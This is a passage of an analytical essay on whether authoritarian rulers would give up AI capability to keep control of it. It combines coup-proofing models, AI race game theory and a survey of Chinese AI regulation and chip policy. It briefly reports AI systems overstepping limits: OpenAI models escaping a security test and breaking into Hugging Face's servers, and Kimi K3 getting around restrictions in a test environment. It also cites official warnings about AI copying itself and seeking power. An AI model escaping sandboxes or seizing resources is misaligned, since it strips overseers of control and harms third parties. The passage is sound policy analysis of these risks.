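Doubling the danger from weakness, *t*, moves the ruler from wanting an almost useless servant to wanting a nearly perfect one. He would want no competence at all if *t* were below about 0.29, and as much as he could get if it were above about 0.67. He wants less competence when servants are more dangerous. With *t* at 0.5, raising *c* to 0.6 lowers the best competence from 0.75 to 0.33.

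The danger from weakness means the risk to the ruler, which can be much smaller than the risk to his country. Saddam, for example, kept power for twelve years after his defeat in 1991. Rulers who can survive defeat, or who have nuclear weapons or a strong ally to protect them, have a low *t* and should be the most willing to accept weak AI.

The example makes rulers look more predictable than they are, because some large mistakes barely reduce their chance of survival. With *t* at 0.5, a ruler who chose the most competent servant would have a 60 per cent chance of survival, about one percentage point less than with the best choice. Two sensible rulers in the same position could therefore choose quite different servants.

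Better control makes the ruler want a more capable servant. If *t* is 0.5 and the ruler can reduce *c* from 0.4 to a third, perhaps through better training, his best choice is the most competent servant available. His chance of survival rises from 61 to 67 per cent, but the risk of betrayal also rises, from 30 to 33 per cent, because the servant is more capable. The ruler is glad to accept the higher risk of betrayal, but other people whom a runaway AI system could harm might not be.

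The result depends on more competent servants being more dangerous. If competence and disloyalty were unrelated, the ruler would always choose the most competent servant. The example also leaves out the possibility of limiting a competent servant's resources. If that worked well, few rulers would need to choose incompetent servants.

### Racing with fewer precautions

The danger from weakness is fixed in the worked example, but in a race it depends on what the rival does. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and some upper limit, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, defined as skill minus safety, wins.

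The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's level of safety. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. They compare three cases. In the first, no team knows any team's skill, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own skill, and in the third, each team knows every team's skill. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

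| Race | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | All teams know everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, skill up to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, skill up to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, skill up to 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, skill up to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, because a team has less reason to take risks when it can live with a rival's success. A wider range of skill also makes it safer, since a team can then gain relatively little by cutting precautions. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own skill and the range of skill is wide. In that case only unskilled teams take large risks, and an unskilled team is less likely to win against more rivals.

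Knowledge can be harmful because a leader can then see how close its rival is. When all information is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.5, the same leader would choose 0.6.

Under the winning rule, the smallest advantage decides the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a state with a lower score sometimes wins. When luck matters a lot, a state gains little by cutting precautions, so both states stay careful. Open information is then often safer than secrecy, because a state that can see it is far behind may stop racing. Secrecy is safer only when a small lead nearly guarantees a win.

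The missile race of the 1950s shows how secrecy can make a state race harder than it needs to. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the United States Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built up its own missiles rapidly, and in 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles to its 40.

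Emery-Xu and colleagues also model races involving autocracies, which they assume mind a disaster less than democracies do, partly because democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. Under this assumption, races involving autocracies are more dangerous, and a democracy is less careful when its rival is an autocracy. The history of coup-proofing suggests a different assumption about one kind of disaster. A dictator may care little if an AI accident kills thousands of his subjects, but a great deal if an AI system could remove him. If autocrats fear loss of control more than elected leaders do, the same model implies that they will make the race safer and that their rivals will also take more care.

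### Laggards and leaders

The race models described so far end after a single round of choices. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a race between two states over many rounds. The states gradually learn about a technology, and because there are many rounds, either can wait instead of deploying it immediately. A state can deploy the most advanced version it knows how to build or an older version it understands better. The most advanced version gives the state a better chance of winning the race, but is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can deploy the technology without risk.

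A close race is sometimes the most dangerous kind, but Stafford and colleagues find that a race can also become safer when the state that is behind catches up. This is the case when enmity is high and the laggard has a fair chance of winning with what it already has. Because it expects to lose if it waits, it gambles on technology that it barely understands. Once it has caught up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. A laggard doesn't take the gamble if it has little hope of winning or can tolerate defeat.

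Whether China would behave like the frustrated laggard depends on whether its leaders see an American lead in AI as a commercial setback or a threat to their rule.

The draft's other main result is that a safer technology can lead to more disasters. In one of its examples, with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their newest version if each deployment carries a risk of disaster below about 17 per cent. If the risk is slightly higher, the laggard waits. Above about 20 per cent the leader waits as well, and if the laggard catches up, both use the safer, older version. An improvement that lowered the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would make both states more reckless. Similarly, better control leads the ruler in the worked example to employ a more capable servant.

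Further improvements reduce the danger once the states already use their newest versions at every stage. Greater enmity never makes the race safer. When there is more than one equilibrium, Stafford and colleagues focus on the safest, so real states could end up in a more dangerous one.

Their conclusion about laggards depends on how races end. In the model, a state can win at any moment, even from behind. They expect that if a race ended only when one side fell so far behind that it gave up, behaviour would be most reckless just before that point. In the model, states also know exactly how advanced their rivals are, which is seldom true when military programmes are secret.

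### A ruler who fears his own AI during a race

Coup-proofing mainly protects the ruler who undertakes it. In most race models, by contrast, a disaster harms everyone, which gives each state less reason to prevent it. An AI system that seized power in one autocracy might stop at the border, like most coups, or it might threaten the whole world.

Stafford and colleagues also examine a version of their race in which a disaster harms only the state that caused it. States then no longer need to deploy early to stop a careless rival from causing a shared disaster, but the main results still hold because each state still fears what the other would do if it won. A ruler may therefore risk losing control of his AI even if he knows that he alone would suffer.

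The ruler gains less from caution if a rival's AI could also escape control and harm him. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that this happens whatever he does. In the worked example with *t* at 0.3, the cautious choice gives him a 70 per cent chance of survival, and choosing the most competent servant gives him 60 per cent. The added risk halves both figures, so caution improves his chance of survival by 5 percentage points instead of 10. Caution is still his best choice if he cares only about survival, but he will be less willing to give up economic growth or prestige for it.

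The effect is stronger if winning the race would let the ruler stop the rival. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with enmity of 0.5 values losing to a perfectly careful rival at 0.5, but losing to one with a safety level of 0.4 at only 0.2, because that rival will probably cause a disaster. A reckless rival makes defeat worse, which amounts to a higher *t*. In the worked example, raising *t* from 0.4 to 0.5 would increase the ruler's preferred competence from 0.50 to 0.75.

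Emery-Xu and colleagues find a related effect when the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster as well as the winner's. Each state then bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. In the simplest version of their model, with enmity at its maximum, states choose half as much safety when the winner's and loser's precautions affect the risk equally as when only the winner's do. The exception is when precautions are so little burden that states would take all of them in the winner-only case.

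An agreement to limit AI would lower *t*, because weakness is less dangerous when the rival is weak too. If *t* fell from 0.5 to 0.3, the ruler in the example would want competence of 0.08 instead of 0.75. An autocrat who fears his own AI might have more to gain from mutual limits than a government that fears only its rival, because he could keep his systems weak for his own protection without falling behind. But a less threatening enemy could make his human officers more dangerous, if McMahon and Slantchev are right that a strong enemy helps keep generals loyal.

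*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022) describes one way to sustain such an agreement. The laggard gives up one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact is self-enforcing if both sides would lose by ending the exchange. When the rewards for being ahead are high, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states is moderate. A ruler would also need to know whether his rival was cheating. Otherwise, he would have to assume a higher *t* and build more capable systems than he wanted.

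All these calculations depend on the ruler knowing how dangerous weakness is. Saddam learned this only by losing battles, and a ruler who is behind in AI may get no such warning. He can see from published tests how far his models trail, but not when the lag would start to endanger his rule.

In the worked example, with *c* at 0.4, underestimating the danger reduces the ruler's chance of survival more than overestimating it does. A ruler who thinks *t* is 0.3 when it is 0.6 chooses a nearly useless servant and has a 44 per cent chance of survival, instead of the 60 per cent he could have had. If he makes the opposite mistake, his chance falls only from 70 to 62 per cent. A ruler who considered the two values equally likely would do best with a competence of 0.64, closer to what he would choose if he were certain of the greater danger. Uncertainty about the race would therefore push him towards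 more capable AI, unless he was equally unsure how dangerous his own systems were.

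## What authoritarian governments do about AI now

If autocrats treat AI as many of them treat their armies, at least one should already be giving up some capability to keep control of it. China is the best place to look, because its companies build more advanced AI than those of any other autocracy. But many of China's restrictions on AI are forms of censorship, which are weak evidence of how much the Communist Party would give up to stop an AI system from acting against it.

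### Approval before release

Since March 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has made large platforms register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Anastasopoulos and Lian explain that companies file details of each system and their own assessment of it, and update the filing when they change the system. A major update can lead to a security review.

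China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. The service's output must uphold "core socialist values" and must not encourage people to subvert the state. An earlier draft required all output to be true and accurate, which no language model could have achieved. The final version requires only that companies take effective steps to improve accuracy.

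A Chinese technical standard of February 2024, replaced by a national standard in November 2025, set out how companies should test their models for forbidden content. Each company had to write at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system and history. The model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of the permitted ones. The limit on needless refusals suggests that the regulators wanted to keep censorship from making chatbots useless.

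The standard lists 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and the theft of trade secrets, but not a system that acts against its operators. The Interim Measures also exempt any system that a company or research institute uses without offering it to the public in China. The exemption is reasonable if the aim is to control what the public reads, but it would be a serious gap in a rule against loss of control, because developers often run their most capable models internally before releasing them.

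The rules have delayed some products. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after the Interim Measures took effect. Part of that delay came from waiting for rules that did not yet exist, so later applicants may have waited less. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the average delay. The approval requirement has not kept many companies out of the market. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of nearly 1,000 large language models in China.

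These rules show that the party will accept some delay in exchange for political control of what chatbots tell people, even during a race with the United States. Censorship probably does little harm to a model's other skills, so the party has not had to choose between censorship and models that are good at mathematics or programming.

### Errors in surveillance

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that autocrats must also accept mistakes in exchange for political control. If surveillance software flags people readily, the police harass harmless ones, and if it flags few, they miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that better software can't remove it, partly because people learn to avoid the behavior the software detects.

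Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is the health code that China used during the Covid pandemic. It gave each person a green, yellow or red status, and a change of colour could stop someone from travelling or leaving home. Some people received a red code by mistake and had no workable way to appeal. In November 2022, after nearly three years of strict controls, protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper. On 7 December the government announced its broadest relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began, while the police went on detaining some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern of tightening and abrupt loosening "threshold whiplash".

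The example shows how a rigid cutoff can provoke the unrest it is meant to prevent. It is weaker evidence about AI, since simple rules could have produced many of the same errors. The lockdowns had also become a heavy economic burden, which gave Beijing another reason to end them.

Like the Digital Dictator's Dilemma, the calibration dilemma comes from controlling people, but one part of the argument also applies to controlling AI. Local officials hide trouble when their superiors demand stability and exaggerate it when their superiors demand vigilance. A government that wants to know when AI systems misbehave has to rely on reports from officials and companies with similar incentives. An engineer whose system has escaped from a test, for example, may be safer not reporting it.

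Russia has used AI surveillance in much the same way. In 2019 the Moscow metro's cameras identified Nikolay Glukhin, an activist who had held a one-man protest. He won a case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, but by then Russia had stopped recognising the court's authority. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the police already suspect. The case shows an autocracy adopting AI to control its citizens, but it isn't evidence that the government limits AI out of fear of the technology.

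### What Chinese officials say about loss of control

Chinese officials were discussing loss of control over AI before the recent publicity about it. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces the idea to a safety framework that China issued in September 2024 under the internet regulator's guidance. Its drafters could not rule out that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. A year later the regulator added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" one of the framework's principles. Thorbecke discusses a newer framework, which warns that AI's development may become self-accelerating.

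Xi Jinping said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". In November *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on global AI governance signed Qing Yuan. According to the essay, the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

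Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to Jacques Thibodeau's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). But the warning takes up one sentence of a long essay, which is mostly about poor countries' lack of access to AI, the slow pace of international rule-making and the harm done by other countries' export controls. In the essay, Qing Yuan wants governments to draw red lines that nobody may cross while leaving industry reasonable room to experiment, and does not call for slowing down.

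Official warnings about AI can also serve China's foreign policy, because a government that wants to lead international rule-making gains something by describing its rival as reckless. In July two OpenAI models broke out of a security test, reached the internet and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan, 2026), a commentary on the incident on *Qiushi*'s website, treats loss of control as a real risk. It blames America's market-led policy for neglecting safety, criticises Europe for holding back innovation with overly strict regulation, and says that refusing to develop AI is not the answer.

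Chinese officials may still be sincere. The 2024 framework came out almost two years before the Hugging Face incident, and its warnings apply to Chinese systems as much as to foreign ones. But officials give up almost nothing by repeating such warnings, so the warnings are evidence that they know of the danger but don't reveal what they would give up to avoid it.

### Human command in the armed forces

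China's military has reason to want AI that obeys. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI in war and found that many Chinese defence experts doubted AI systems were trustworthy enough for combat. Qing Yuan warns that automated command systems leave less time for decisions and that an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict. In September 2026 Sun Lei, a Chinese diplomat at the United Nations, urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race.

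Keeping people in command would slow the military somewhat, so it is closer to a real sacrifice than a general warning is. But the defence experts' articles are advice and analysis, and Sun was speaking to other governments. Neither shows that the army has rejected or delayed a useful weapon because commanders could not control it. Military secrecy would make such a decision hard to detect, so the lack of public examples is not strong evidence that none has been made.

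Chinese statements about "human control" of AI weapons also don't specify whether officers or leaders in the capital would have that control. Xi has removed most of his senior generals, in some cases partly for alleged disloyalty. If an AI weapon needs an officer's approval before it fires, Xi must be able to trust that officer. A leader who feared his officers more than his software might prefer a system that took orders directly from the capital, even if it was less reliable.

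### From warnings to rules

The clearest official action on controllability so far concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines that list "operational loss of control" among the risks. Developers must improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. Users should keep the final say over decisions an agent makes by itself.

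These requirements directly address whether people can correct and stop a system. Strict enforcement could reduce how much work agents do, because they would have to wait for approval. No Chinese company seems to have publicly delayed or withdrawn an agent because of the requirements. The Straits Times also notes that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments.

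China has been slow to pass a broader AI law. On 31 July 2026 Jiang Yi, a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's planning agency, said the agency would speed up work on the law. He also said that AI should develop both quickly and steadily, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. In August a foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating its research into AI legislation. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director at the planning agency, again promised faster legislation, and safety standards covering AI systems from development to use.

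Wang said that developers and operators would have to manage risks more carefully and disclose safety incidents and weaknesses, according to Ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). But the government would also give companies transition periods and guidance to make complying easier, and set up regulatory sandboxes in particular industries, where companies can try new products under looser rules.

A standard for AI's whole life cycle could close the gap that the Interim Measures leave for internal models, depending on what it requires before a company trains or uses a system privately. Requiring companies to stop training after a serious incident would be a much better sign that the government was willing to make sacrifices for controllable AI than requiring them to keep records, which would be a small burden.

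Beijing has been more forceful in controlling the people who run the AI industry. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (2026), the political scientist José Kaire writes that Xi has put one of his closest allies in charge of the Central Science and Technology Commission. The state promotes AI firms that share Xi's priorities, and it disciplines entrepreneurs who are more independent. Kaire thinks the new AI elite might become an alternative base of support for Xi and give him more freedom in dealing with established elites, but says nobody knows yet how far this will go.

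This is the closest parallel to coup-proofing in China's AI policy. Xi appears to be putting trusted people in sensitive posts, as Asad and Saddam did. Such appointments may reduce the danger that an executive or official will turn an AI system against the leadership, but they don't reduce the danger that a system will disobey everyone.

### Open models and fast deployment

China's leading companies release their best models with open weights, so they cannot recall the copies that people download, correct a flaw in those copies or switch them off. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, lists Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as three important recent models, and all three have open weights.

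In July China's planning agency published an action plan for international cooperation on AI that promotes the sharing of large models, as Yicai's *事关人工智能，国家发展改革委，最新发布* (2026) reports. The plan also calls for cooperation on safety. Ifeng cites research by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face, which found that Chinese models accounted for 17.1 per cent of worldwide downloads of open models over a year, compared with 15.8 per cent for American ones. Developers have built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen series.

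Open release fits badly with some of the government's warnings. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that two advanced American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. Ten days later Zhou praised GLM-5.3 for scoring 84.5 on a test of finding software weaknesses, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5. If a closed American model with this ability is a danger to China, an open Chinese one could be too, because criminals and foreign governments can use it without permission.

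Chinese developers answer that open models also help defenders, who can inspect and adapt them. Hugging Face used an earlier GLM model to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents, after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. This is a good argument about cybersecurity but a weaker one about loss of control, because an owner who can't withdraw a model has lost one of the main ways to stop it.

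In August Kimi K3 got around the restrictions in a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. The escape did not threaten the Chinese government, and today's open models are probably too weak to overthrow any state. Xi could therefore allow their release now and still intend to restrict more dangerous models later. If so, China's present policy is weak evidence of what he would do with a system that could threaten him. It does suggest that he doesn't yet think the best Chinese models could.

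Open weights also weaken censorship, since users can retrain a downloaded model to answer forbidden questions. The party seems willing to accept this in exchange for foreign users, faster improvement and influence over global standards. Censorship weakens mainly on computers the party can't control, while services for the Chinese public still have to follow the content rules.

Chinese industry is adopting AI quickly. Xin Guobin, a vice minister of industry, said in August that companies use it at every stage from research and design to production, inspection and maintenance, according to the Xinhua report *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). By then, China had written almost 200 AI standards. Standards can make fast adoption safer, but officials present them as a way to guide growth, and there is little sign that they have slowed it.

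Some Chinese developers also want AI to do more of the work of improving AI. Thibodeau reports that Zhipu aims to make its next model "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls such self-improvement "a very plain idea". The government's own safety frameworks warn about this kind of acceleration. Yet according to Thorbecke, officials have dismissed some foreign warnings as "fearmongering" and see calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. By December, though, she thought it was becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat safety as a side issue (*The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

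### The price of domestic chips

China's leaders have given up more AI capability by restricting chip purchases than by imposing any safety rule. The United States bars Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, from selling China its most powerful AI processors but allows it to sell the older H200. Chinese companies want the H200, but Beijing has restricted how many they can buy.

In July 2026 Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of Nvidia H200 chips. Each company had to say how many it wanted and why, and the total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). That was less than half of what the companies had requested, Zafar (2026) reports in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*. In early November hundreds of thousands of H200s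 were still unused in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them into the mainland, according to a Russian report by CNews, *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны* (2026).

Beijing wants to protect its chip industry and is concerned about cybersecurity. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw the July decision as temporary relief for companies that needed chips to train models, with self-sufficiency still the goal. Companies have moved more of their spending to Chinese suppliers (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip buyers turn from Nvidia to local suppliers*), but they still buy foreign chips when they can. In October, Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had ordered more than 3 million units of a new Nvidia graphics card, with a total list price of over $35 billion (*China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says*, 2026). Nvidia could not promise to deliver them.

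In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI estimated how many of Huawei's Ascend chips a large data centre in Inner Mongolia could run. They used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on the roofs, then estimated how much electricity the computers inside could use, and from that the number of chips.

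They concluded that Horinger was running about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, so the whole site equals about 81,000 H100s, though the total could plausibly be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. The table compares the site with other amounts of computing power. It counts an H200 as one H100 because the two calculate at about the same speed, although the H200 has more memory.

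| Computing power | Approximate equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|
| Huawei's Horinger site | 81,000 |
| H200 purchases that Beijing considered allowing | Up to 200,000 |
| All Ascend 910C chips sold by March 2026 | 690,000 |
| Foreign computing that China rents over the internet, 2026 | 1 million |
| Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee | 1.1 million |

If companies asked for more than 400,000 H200s and Beijing allowed 200,000, it denied those companies at least two and a half times the computing power of Horinger, which is probably one of China's largest AI data centres. That is a lot to give up during a race. But most of China's gap with the United States was not Beijing's choice. Cottier and Bye blame American export controls for Huawei's lag in chip performance and efficiency. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei produces about one twenty-fifth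 as much total computing power as Nvidia.

Chinese companies rent computers abroad, which makes up for much of the computing power they lose to US sanctions. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts the foreign computing power available to them at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Relying on rented computers undermines the independence Beijing is seeking, since a foreign government could cut off access to them more easily than it could take back chips already in China.

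China's chip policy protects it from a foreign supplier. Similarly, a ruler might equip his army with worse rifles from his own factories because an enemy could stop selling him better ones, but this wouldn't make his soldiers more loyal. If Beijing fears that Nvidia's chips contain a hidden way to disable them, the policy also helps protect its computers from the United States, but it doesn't help Beijing control its own AI systems or officials.

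The policy shows that China's leaders will accept less computing power now for greater security later, but not that they would do so when rivalry gave them a reason not to. Competition with the United States is a major reason to want domestic chips, and the sacrifice may eventually give China a stronger industry, while precautions against loss of control may never bring such a benefit.

Saudi Arabia, whose coup-proofed forces Quinlivan studied, has instead chosen to depend on American chips. In November 2025 the United States Commerce Department allowed Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met American security and reporting requirements. By Epoch AI's conversion, those chips would provide about as much computing power as Horinger. The Saudi monarchy already relies on American protection, so depending on American chips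 adds less to its risks. Two autocracies can therefore value independence very differently, and neither choice shows what the ruler would pay to make an AI system obey him.

### What OpenAI paid

OpenAI, a private company with no ruler to protect, offers a useful baseline. It competes with Anthropic, Google and others, but it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

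OpenAI has since removed live internet access from all training of its frontier models. It can also use one central system to stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures help with control because they limit what a model can reach and make it easier to stop.

The pause lasted eleven days, about 3 per cent of a year. It may have set OpenAI back by less than that if the company used the idle processors for other work, or by more if it delayed later projects. Losing live internet access could matter more in the long run, since models that will work online have to practise in some other way. OpenAI has not shown how much capability it gave up.

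OpenAI acted after things had gone wrong: its models had broken into Hugging Face's servers just two months earlier. Saddam and Stalin also changed course after failures, though they took much longer. OpenAI may have had less to lose from pausing than a laggard would, because a leading developer can stop for eleven days and still be ahead of most rivals. Public criticism and the prospect of regulation gave it further reasons to act.

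No Chinese developer is publicly known to have paused work in a comparable way, and the Chinese government has not announced a pause. Chinese companies may have stopped work privately, and they disclose less about incidents than OpenAI does. But if autocrats were unusually willing to make sacrifices for control of AI, they should give up more for it than a company facing strong competition. On the public evidence, OpenAI has given up more for controllability in 2026 than China's government has required any company to give up.

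### Agreements that cost little

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. China and the United States did not sign. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

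China's absence is weak evidence of whether autocrats would make sacrifices to control AI. The United States, the leading democracy in AI, also stayed out, and signing would have required few sacrifices. A government might refuse to sign for diplomatic reasons and still impose strict controls at home.

Beijing and Washington have instead dealt with each other directly. At a summit in September they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for communicating about incidents, according to Ifeng. Xi and Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short official record of the meeting adds little detail, Thibodeau notes.

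An agreement to keep humans involved could slow both armies in a war, so honoring it would mean sacrificing speed for control. It would also be hard to verify, because an officer who approves every recommendation within a second looks much the same on paper as one who considers each.
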